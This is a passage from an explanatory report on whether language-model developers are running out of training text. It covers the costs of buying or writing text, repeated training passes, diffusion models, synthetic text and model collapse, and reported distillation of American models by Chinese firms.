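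Companies can also pay for text. In 2024 OpenAI and Google were racing to secure good sources and sometimes paying for them, according to The Star's *AI ‘gold rush’ for chatbot training data* (2024). Companies rarely publish the terms of these deals, so the best-known price for text comes from a lawsuit. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle Bartz v. Anthropic, a case about roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. If the average book has 100,000 words, that is a little over 2 cents per token, and 15 trillion tokens would cost more than $300 billion at that price.

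This was compensation for piracy, however, and is much too high as an estimate of what a licence would cost. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so a laboratory could buy a copy and scan it for perhaps $20, less than a hundredth of the settlement price per book.

Paying people to write new text would also be expensive. Villalobos and colleagues imagined 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day. With no days off, they would produce 70 trillion words in a year, nearly as many as in all the distinct usable text on the web, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. The table uses an assumed wage bill of $300 billion and the earlier estimates for disks and for training a 100-billion-parameter model.

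| | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement | $23,000 |
| Paying people to write new text | $3,200 |
| Buying books at $20 each | $150 |
| Training on the text once | $0.83 |
| Disk for one copy | $0.00016 |

Writing a token costs nearly 4,000 times as much as training on it, and about 20 million times as much as storing it. For a model with a trillion parameters, writing a token would cost closer to 400 times as much as training on it. These ratios strongly support the claim that creating text is the expensive step. But they also mean that a laboratory with money to spare would improve its model far more by buying compute than by buying ordinary prose. It makes sense to pay writers only for text that teaches a model something it can't get from the web, such as how an expert solves an unusual problem.

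If courts or lawmakers required laboratories to pay for all the text they copy from the web, they could easily owe writers more than they spend on chips. *The Common Pile v0.1* cites an estimate that paying the writers would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages.

### Messages and other private text

People write far more than they publish. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold around 760 trillion tokens. They counted the text on four platforms and divided each count by the platform's share of web traffic. The four estimates ranged from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, so the average is very rough.

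Messaging apps add a similar amount. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and the average WhatsApp message in one sample had 5.66 words. The paper converts this to 4.5 tokens, but a token is shorter than a word, so the number should be about 7. At that rate, the apps would carry about 260 trillion tokens a year, not the paper's 165 trillion. Email could add another 600 trillion a year if a tenth of all emails are unique.

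Adding closed platforms and messages to a generous estimate of the indexed web gives about 3,000 trillion tokens before any filtering. According to the paper, this would delay a shortage by only a year and a half. The delay is short because demand doubles every year, which would quickly offset a tripling of the stock.

No laboratory could use all the private text people write, because it is split between rival companies and much of it is probably poor training material. Training on private messages would also seriously violate privacy, since models can repeat passages from their training data. A chatbot company has easier access to its own users' conversations, which show what people want from a model and where it fails. But it would still need the users' consent, and they would have to write an enormous amount to match the quantity of text on the web.

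### Has data peaked?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, gave the best-known statement of the view that text has already run out. In a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, he said AI had reached "peak data". Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes him as saying "the data is not growing because we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and predicted that pretraining in its familiar form would end. He expected agents and synthetic data to come next.

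People took this seriously because Sutskever had done so much to promote the idea that larger models and datasets would keep bringing progress. A few weeks earlier he had told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off, which *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* called "a big deal".

He was right that supply is nearly fixed compared with demand. The indexed web grows by at most about 10 percent a year, while training sets were more than doubling. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes high-quality human data as increasingly limited and gives this as a reason to learn more from each token.

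But the claim that the data had already run out was premature, at least for most developers. Four months after Sutskever's talk, Alibaba released Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as its model of the previous September. OpenAI may have been closer to the limit than Alibaba, and Sutskever had left OpenAI only seven months before the talk, so he may have known things that outsiders didn't. The fossil fuel comparison is also misleading in one respect, because training on text doesn't use it up.

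Another reply is that pretraining slowed for reasons that had little to do with data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that companies ran out of chips and also found more efficient ways to turn compute into better performance. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for around three months. A run a hundred times larger would need about 800,000 of the newer H100 chips for a similar period, and by one estimate OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total, which it also needed to serve users. If this is right, computing power was what limited pretraining at the time, and models would have stopped growing even with unlimited text.

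This explanation suggests that the shortage of text will come later, once there are enough chips. A commenter in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argued that text was running out but that models trained with 2024 levels of compute should still have more than enough. The commenter expected training compute to grow 100-fold to 400-fold over the best models then in use, probably by 2029 to 2031. By the square-root rule, models trained with that much compute would need 10 to 20 times as much text. If the best models at the time had used 30 trillion to 40 trillion tokens, the new ones would need 300 trillion to 800 trillion, at least as much as the whole effective stock.

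## Training repeatedly on the same text

The estimated effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already counts each distinct usable token about three times, because a laboratory can train on the same text more than once. If many more complete passes through the dataset were useful, laboratories could use computing power in place of new writing for much longer. Experiments suggest that this works up to a point, but that the computing power needed for each further gain rises steeply.

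### What a repeated token is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, using up to 900 billion training tokens and up to 1,500 passes over the same text. In their clearest comparison, they varied only the number of distinct tokens, keeping model size and total training tokens the same. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

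They then replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla law with an effective number, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. The formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, so the fifteenth is worth about 37 percent of a fresh pass. For four passes, R is 3, and D′ is 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or 3.7, times U. D′ never exceeds 16 times U, however large R gets.

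| Passes | Worth in fresh passes | Compute cost of further progress, relative to new text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 1.2 times |
| 16 | 10.5 | 2.7 times |
| 40 | 14.9 | 13 times |
| 100 | 16.0 | Over 700 times |

If the formula held for the whole web, forty passes over its 100 trillion distinct usable tokens would be equivalent to about 1,500 trillion new tokens, or five times the effective stock. Because training sets grow 2.1-fold a year, that would delay a shortage by only about two years.

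### When extra passes do harm

Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that in their formula more passes can never make a model worse, although in practice they can. A model trained too often on the same text starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues trained hundreds of models on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens and added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest version the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant and N is the number of parameters. The new law fits much better than Muennighoff and colleagues' 2023 formula, even on the training runs from their own study.

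The penalty changes how a laboratory should divide its compute between model size and passes over the data. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the best choice under the 2023 formula is a 950-million-parameter model trained for seven passes, while under the new law it is a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one.

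*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) gives the most direct measurements of the value of repeated text. It compares models of 23 million to 361 million parameters trained on repeated text with the same models trained in a single pass on different amounts of fresh text. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as fresh text. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes. The 2023 formula puts that point at about 25 passes.

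They also found that extra compute eventually stops helping. With 500 million distinct tokens, their fitted formulas give the lowest loss for a 164-million-parameter model trained for 5.3 passes. Increasing either the model size or the number of passes beyond that raises the loss. By the same fit, the best model for a single pass over that text would have about 20 million parameters, so extra compute helps until it reaches about 40 times what that single pass uses. At the recent growth rate of training compute, a 40-fold increase takes about two and a half years.

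### Stronger regularisation and groups of models

Overfitting results partly from the training recipe. Developers usually limit it with weight decay, a form of regularisation that makes memorising harder by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. The usual setting is 0.1, and Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent.

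Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model they could get from 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With the usual recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With about 30 times the usual weight decay, larger models kept getting better. The team then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions (ensembling). Five models of 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the usual recipe would have done with 3.75 times as much text. By extrapolating to models of unlimited size and number, the team estimated that this factor would reach 5.17. The usual recipe also repeats its text, so these gains come on top of those from ordinary repetition.

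They take a lot of compute, though. If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the team's tuning rule implies, training took about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, some 11,000 times what the Chinchilla rule prescribes for 200 million tokens. Under that rule, the same compute would be enough to train a model on about 21 billion tokens of fresh text. Using the result can take much less compute than producing it, because a single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on the output of an eight-model ensemble kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

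### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random positions, using the text on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict the next token. The hidden positions change on each pass through the text, so the model trains on a somewhat different task each time, which should delay memorisation.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary (autoregressive) models on 25 million to 100 million distinct tokens. They fitted the 2023 formula and got an R* of about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for ordinary ones. With 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model had a loss of 3.55 after 500 passes, while the best ordinary model had 3.71 after 50.

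*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage with more text. Its one-billion-parameter diffusion model did about as well on 500 million distinct tokens as an ordinary model did on 1.5 billion. The paper estimated that diffusion models need over 100 times as much training compute as ordinary ones to reach their best performance.

Much of the advantage seems to come from comparing diffusion models with poorly regularised ordinary ones. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, point out that the earlier comparisons used a weight decay of only 0.1. They repeated the test on 100 million tokens with 257-million-parameter models:

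| | Loss, weight decay of 0.1 | Loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion model | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the two kinds of model are about equal once both have strong weight decay. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also attributes diffusion models' advantage mainly to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models can match it with suitable regularisation. Xu and colleagues still found a benefit from hiding tokens when they combined it with strong weight decay in ordinary models, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text.

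Diffusion models may also need less compute than researchers thought. An earlier study found that they needed 16 times as much as ordinary models. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a much smaller gap, based on about 1,700 training runs with newer techniques.

### Do the gains carry over to trillions of tokens?

Most of these experiments used fewer than 10 billion distinct tokens, while the web has about 100 trillion usable ones. The largest direct test of heavy repetition appears to be by Ni and colleagues, who trained a diffusion model and an ordinary one, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 passes over 10 billion distinct tokens, mostly Python code (1.5 trillion training tokens per model). The diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on coding tests and was still improving at the end, although the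 ordinary model again had a weight decay of only 0.1. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test with trillions of distinct tokens. Kim and colleagues found that their fivefold gain held from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, but the web has about 60,000 times as many usable tokens as their largest test.

Some evidence suggests that repetition becomes less useful at larger scales. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that R* shrinks as models grow and as the number of tokens per parameter rises, based on models of up to 600 million parameters trained on up to 30 billion fresh tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter, the paper's formula gives an R* of about 0.6. Endless repetition would then be worth only about 1.6 passes over fresh data, a tenth of the 2023 ceiling.

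This is probably too pessimistic, since it extrapolates to a model over 100 times larger than any they trained. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model from 2023, the same formula predicts that four passes would raise the loss by about 2 percent, but Muennighoff and colleagues measured a rise of 0.5 percent. The two teams used different text, so this is only a rough check. Chai and Xiong also found that repeats gain value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, the opposite of what Qin and colleagues found. They argue that calculating a repeat's value from a fitted formula magnifies small errors.

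The best number of training passes falls as models get larger, unless the amount of text grows too. On a fixed set of text, Chai and Xiong found that it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. Laboratories have so far increased both together, so a few passes should remain worthwhile for larger models. Once the amount of text stops growing, however, the best number will fall with each larger model.

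The more elaborate methods would need far too much compute to apply to the whole web. Applying the five-model ensemble to 100 trillion tokens, with the models scaled up in proportion, would take about 3 × 10^31 operations. That is over 60,000 times the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. At the recent pace, training compute would take seven to eight years to grow that much.

Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the compute diffusion models need to overtake ordinary models grows as the amount of text to the power of 2.17, so ten times as much text requires about 150 times the compute. Their formula gives 5 × 10^32 operations for 100 trillion tokens. That estimate may well be too high, because the same formula gives about 10^24 operations for 10 billion tokens, and Ni's diffusion model overtook an ordinary model with less than a fiftieth of that. But even a hundredth of the estimate for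 100 trillion tokens would be out of reach for years.

These methods are more practical where text is scarce, as it is in some languages and specialised subjects. One filtered web collection has roughly a hundred million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. In mathematics, Kim and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further training on 4 billion tokens, and an ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original recipe scored 39.2 percent. The team describes this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favours the ensemble, whose models were trained on smaller batches. That change accounted for about 4 of the 10 points the team gained over the original recipe on 4 billion tokens.

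### Choosing what to repeat

A laboratory can also get more from a fixed stock of text by training only on the best of it, but it then has to repeat what remains. For example, it could make ten passes over the best tenth instead of one pass over everything. By the 2023 formula, ten passes are worth 7.8 passes over fresh text, so filtering helps if the model learns at least 1.3 times as much per token from the selected text as from the average. If the laboratory keeps only a fortieth and makes 40 passes, the selected text has to be 2.7 times as good. Strict filtering therefore becomes less useful as compute grows relative to text.

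Muennighoff and colleagues tested ways to filter training text on 4.2-billion-parameter models, each trained on 84 billion tokens and scored on 19 language tasks. They kept the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and made nearly two passes over it. This improved the scores, but removing duplicates did not. Replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not lower the scores. They suggest that doubling a dataset with code and then making four passes over it should be about as good as having eight times as much text.

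The best number of repeats also depends on the subject. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, repeated small collections of high-quality text inside a larger mix of web pages that they used only once. The best number of passes was five or six for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. For mathematics, four passes over a small collection were nearly as good as one pass over a collection four times as large. For Wikipedia, repeated text became a much worse substitute for new text beyond two passes, perhaps because an encyclopedia is mostly separate facts that a model can't work out from other articles.

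### What new text becomes worth

When the stock of text is fixed, progress requires more compute well before it stops, which makes new text more valuable. The 2023 formula gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose a laboratory keeps its model size and total training tokens fixed and replaces one repeated token with a new one. After 4 passes, this improves the model as much as training on about half a repeated token more. After 16 passes, it is equivalent to training on 12 more repeated tokens, and after 40 passes, 160 more.

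Training a 100-billion-parameter model on a million tokens costs about $0.83, by the earlier estimate. A million new tokens would therefore be worth about $0.45 after 4 passes, $10 after 16 and $130 after 40. Books at $20 each cost about $150 per million tokens, so the laboratory would do better to make slightly more than 40 passes over its text before buying them.

Training a model with a trillion parameters costs ten times as much. Buying books would then pay off after about 19 passes, and paying people to write new text, at $3,200 per million tokens, after about 50. New text would be worth buying much sooner if repeats lose value as quickly as Chai and Xiong measured, and later with stronger weight decay.

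## Text written by models

New text becomes valuable once a laboratory has trained on its old text many times, and language models can write it cheaply. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes using a small model to write 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 6 cents per million tokens, or about one fifty-thousandth of the cost of paying people to write them.

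Experiments suggest that training on model-written text helps, particularly when human text is scarce, but that the gains from any fixed stock of human text eventually run out. If model-written text were as useful for training as human text, the shortage would be over, because creating data would cost less than training on it.

### Where new information can come from

Model-written training text, usually called synthetic text, comes in four main kinds:

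| Kind | Example | Possible sources of new information |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | A model rewrites a web page about bicycle repair as questions and answers | The page, and the model's own training data |
| Text from prompts | A model writes a textbook chapter on bicycle repair from a few keywords | The model's training data, and the keywords |
| Distillation | A developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers about bicycles | The stronger model's training |
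| Checked solutions | A model solves gear-ratio problems many times, and a program keeps the correct solutions | The program's verdicts |

The kinds overlap. If a strong model rewrites web pages for a weaker one, the weaker model may learn from the original pages or from the strong model's additions, and most experiments can't separate the two.

A model's output can't contain more information about the world than its training data and prompts did, which follows from the data processing inequality. If W is the world, X is the text a model trained on and S is the text it writes with no further input, then I(W; S) ≤ I(W; X), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. By this standard, a laboratory that trains a model on the model's own unchecked output creates no data.

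But the inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to work out what data implies. A multiplication table follows entirely from the rules of arithmetic, yet it is very useful to a child. Similarly, a model might learn more from seeing a fact in five different forms than from seeing one form five times. Checked solutions can also add new information, because the check comes from outside the model. If a program accepts one attempt in eight, each accepted solution carries up to 3 bits (log₂ 8) of information that the model lacked.

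### Model collapse

Synthetic text could also make later models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a chain of models, each on the output of the one before. They first fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity from 115 to 34. Then they split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model in the chain.

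When the team kept none of the original articles, later models got worse at predicting real ones, though they still did far better than the score of 115 they would have had without further training. When each new model also trained on a random tenth of the original data, the damage was minor. The later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some errors that the first model would never have made. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model drifted into text about translation into more than 100 languages.

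When models train on text written by other models, rare cases disappear first. Suppose a word appears once in a corpus of a million words. A model learns the frequency of every word perfectly and writes a new million-word corpus by drawing words at random. The rare word will appear once on average, but it has a 37 percent chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, no later model trained this way can learn it.

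Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out what happens when this process repeats. A word that appears λ times in the original corpus survives k rounds with a probability of about

1 − e^(−λ × g_k)

where g_1 is 1 and each later value is g_k = 1 − e^(−g_(k−1)). The formula gives these chances of survival:

| Appearances in the original | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
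|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 96% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 86% |

The surviving words become more common. Words that appeared once in the original corpus still appear once on average if the lost words are counted as zero, so the 16 percent that remain after ten rounds appear about six times each. The corpus stays the same length, but its vocabulary shrinks.

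Common words last a long time, because the number of rounds it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original text. Suresh and colleagues therefore expect collapse to be slow when the corpus is large. If facts behave like words, which is only a rough analogy, a fact on a thousand web pages would last for hundreds of rounds, while a fact on a single page could disappear in the first.

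The 2024 experiment was also a harsh test. The model was tiny, and the team generated text by searching for the most likely continuation, which probably removes variety faster than random sampling would. The harshest condition was discarding all the original data, which no laboratory has a reason to do.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a dataset of the same size, and the team either discarded the earlier data or kept everything. The loss rose from one model to the next when they replaced the data, and it stayed level or fell when they kept it. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the comparison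 is still fair.)

Keeping the data didn't work perfectly for every kind of model. With a model that generated pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

The team also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model that predicts an output as a weighted sum of d inputs. If someone fits it to T real measurements with noise of variance σ², its expected squared error is

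e = σ²d/(T − d − 1).

The fitted model then generates T new outputs, with fresh noise, for the next model to fit. If each model is fitted only to the latest batch, its error is the previous model's error plus an independent error of size e. After n rounds, the total is n × e, which grows without limit.

If every batch stays in the dataset, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise shifts the fit by only 1/i as much, so it adds only 1/i² as much squared error. The total is

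e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times e. The team also considered a case in between, in which each new dataset is entirely synthetic but larger than the last. The 1/i² then becomes 1/i, and the error keeps growing, though very slowly.

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger datasets | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real data only) | 1.00e | 1.00e | 1.00e |
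| 10 | 10e | 2.93e | 1.55e |
| 100 | 100e | 5.19e | 1.63e |

Collapse is therefore probably not a serious danger for a laboratory that keeps its old web archives. But the first model in the table is still the best, because every synthetic batch makes the fit slightly worse, even when the real data stay in the dataset. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise warns that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. A laboratory short of text needs synthetic data that improve its models, and linear regression can't show whether synthetic data can do that, because its synthetic data are only noisy copies.

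### Mixing synthetic and human text

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested training on text written by models in over 1,000 runs at Meta, with models of up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion training tokens. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages, either in clear prose like Wikipedia's or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters from keywords.

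Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on the original web pages. But with large training sets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Model-written textbook chapters alone were clearly worse than web pages, and the best mixture for smaller models often contained less than 5 percent textbook chapters. This fits the idea that rephrasing works because the source pages keep supplying variety, whereas a model writing from a few keywords has to rely on what it learned in training.

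A leading laboratory would probably gain less than the five- to tenfold speed-up in the experiment. The experiment used unfiltered web pages, and rewriting a messy page removes much of the junk that a good filter would. Synthetic text also helped larger models less in the experiment, and the largest model tested was tiny by current standards.

Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Hugging Face, compared synthetic text with web text that was already well filtered. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 tests. The best filtered web collection scored 13.77. The team then had a one-billion-parameter model turn web pages into four formats:

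| Format | Half synthetic, half web text | Synthetic text only |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.31 | 15.20 |
| Tables | 14.83 | 13.74 |
| Frequently asked questions | 14.45 | 13.12 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 | 12.32 |

All four mixtures beat the filtered web text, but when used alone, three of the four formats did slightly or much worse than that text. The models trained on synthetic text improved most at answering questions about a passage and got worse at tests of everyday common sense. Niklaus and colleagues say some of the gain may have come from training on text laid out like the tests.

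Kang and colleagues found that the best share of synthetic text was about 30 percent for rephrased text, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores at 60 to 80 percent. The results may differ mostly because Kang's team scored models on predicting ordinary prose and Niklaus's team used exam-style questions.

Larger models don't always write better training text. In the Meta experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote better text than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one brought no further gain. In the Hugging Face experiments, the gains mostly stopped at one billion parameters. Rephrasing therefore seems to help mainly by presenting the page's content in a new way. If it helped mainly by passing on the model's knowledge, we would expect the largest models to write the best text.

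Variety also mattered more than accuracy. One model followed its instructions perfectly, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same word. Another gave complete solutions only 68 percent of the time, yet models trained on its more varied text were better.

Rephrasing could also let laboratories use web pages that they now throw away. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote pages with low quality ratings as tutorials. The original pages scored only 8.83 as training data. A mixture of the tutorials and high-quality pages scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for high-quality pages alone. But even if rewriting made all web text usable, it would delay a shortage by only about two years.

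Developers already use synthetic text on a very large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models for which the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. The largest model drew on a dataset of 20 trillion tokens. The report is good evidence that developers can afford trillions of synthetic tokens, but weak evidence of how much those tokens help, because DatologyAI sells such data.

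### Is there a ceiling?

Most of these experiments generated text with a model that had trained on far more text than the model they were training. A laboratory that has used up the whole web can't do that. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that laboratory's situation by using no outside model.

They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of web pages. Then they found pairs of related pages in the set, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it, and trained the model to write the second page from the first. This model wrote new pages related to the old ones. Given a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, for example, it wrote an essay on espresso machines. They then trained a new model on both the real and the synthetic pages, and compared it with one trained repeatedly on the real pages alone and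 one trained on far more real text. All three models trained on the same number of tokens.

| | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct real tokens | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Total training tokens | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Average score, repeated real text | 47.7 | 55.4 |
| Average score, synthetic text added | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| Average score, much more real text | 53.2 | 57.1 |

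The synthetic pages produced 42 percent of the gain from more real text in the smaller test and 48 percent in the larger one. This is the best evidence here that a model can learn more from text by rewriting it than by rereading it, even when the rewriting adds no new information. But the comparison leaves out the compute the team used to write the synthetic pages.

The advantage shrank when measured more directly, by how well the models predicted text. On two measures of this, the synthetic text provided about half as much improvement as real text in the smaller test and about a sixth as much in the larger one. It did as well as real text on a third measure, so the decline may not be general. An automatic check also found factual errors in 8.7 percent of the synthetic pages in the larger test, compared with 1.8 percent of the real pages.

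*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the best share of this kind of synthetic text was about 12.5 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25 percent for a 6-billion-parameter one. Kang and colleagues had found that larger models did better with less synthetic text. The results probably differ because Kang and colleagues used only fresh web text, while the alternative to synthetic text in the 2026 paper was repeating the same pages up to 20 times, which harms larger models more.

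*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) has the clearest sign of diminishing returns. The experiment allowed unlimited training on a fixed set of web pages and up to 32 rewritten versions of each page. With all 32, the gain equaled that from having 1.48 times as much real text. The rewritten versions averaged 708 tokens and the originals 1,243, so the 32 versions added about 18 synthetic tokens for each real one. Each synthetic token was therefore worth about a fortieth of a new real token.

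Forty million synthetic tokens would cost about $2.40 to write at 6 cents per million. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on them once would add $33, for a total of about $35, compared with $150 for a million tokens of books. Synthetic text is therefore worth making even when a model learns very little from it. But the gains flatten out, so a laboratory can't get ten times the benefit by rewriting each page 320 times. Joining the versions into longer documents helped somewhat, and better methods may well raise the limit further.

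*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives only weak evidence for its finding that gains from synthetic data level off at about 300 billion tokens. The team gave finished models extra training on maths questions, which is a different problem from pretraining. Its largest dataset had 4.5 billion tokens, so the 300 billion figure comes from extending a curve 67-fold. A stronger model wrote all the answers and nobody checked them, so we would expect the gains to level off eventually anyway.

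The same team ran a smaller but more informative experiment, generating up to 300,000 maths questions from only 2,000 web pages. When the team only rephrased existing questions, scores soon stopped improving. When it had a model pick out mathematical concepts from the pages and combine them in new ways, scores were still rising at 150 questions per page. How far scores can rise evidently depends on the method, and nobody knows the limit for the best one.

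### Distillation by Chinese developers

Distillation avoids the cost of creating data by copying the results of someone else's work. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. China rejected the accusation the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026).

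A few billion tokens is very little text, since even 10 billion would be 0.03 percent of the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain its V4 model. If distillation explains much of China's progress, the copied answers must be unusually valuable, most likely in the later stages of training, when a developer teaches a model to solve hard problems. Paying people to write 10 billion tokens of ordinary prose would cost $32 million, and expert solutions would cost far more.

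AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model on answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers and translated them, which gave them 10,750 training examples. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to companies short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then use it many times.

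People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason" for the rapid progress, according to Just Security.

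The documents are good evidence that the practice is common, but they don't show how much it contributes. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, and no Chinese developer seems to have published such a comparison for a leading model. The claim that distillation is the main reason is also doubtful because these companies had to do much else well, including pretraining their models on tens of trillions of tokens. A few billion copied tokens could not have replaced that.

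### Can distillation advance the frontier?

A model that learns only by imitating another is unlikely to surpass it. Yang and colleagues cite a case in which text from a stronger model was up to seven times as effective as real data, but add that the student model's performance quickly converges to the teacher's. The White House made a similar point in an April 2026 memo, saying that copies of American models don't match the originals' full capabilities but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

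Copying also leaves a developer dependent on the company it copies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued in the same memo that abilities copied this way may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation. The Shanghai researchers worried that relying too much on distillation would stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

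A student model can overtake its teacher in a few ways. Its developer can copy from several models and combine their strengths. The US agencies listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. The developer can also add its own data, or spend the money saved by copying on more experiments. Copying one's own models can help too, as it did when Kim and colleagues trained a small model partly on an ensemble's output.

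These methods could plausibly put a follower slightly ahead, but they are much less useful to the company that already has the strongest model. It can distil that model into smaller ones that are cheaper to run and rewrite its existing text in new forms. But to get information that none of its models has, it needs another source, such as a program that checks which of a model's attempts are correct.

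## Tasks that a computer can check

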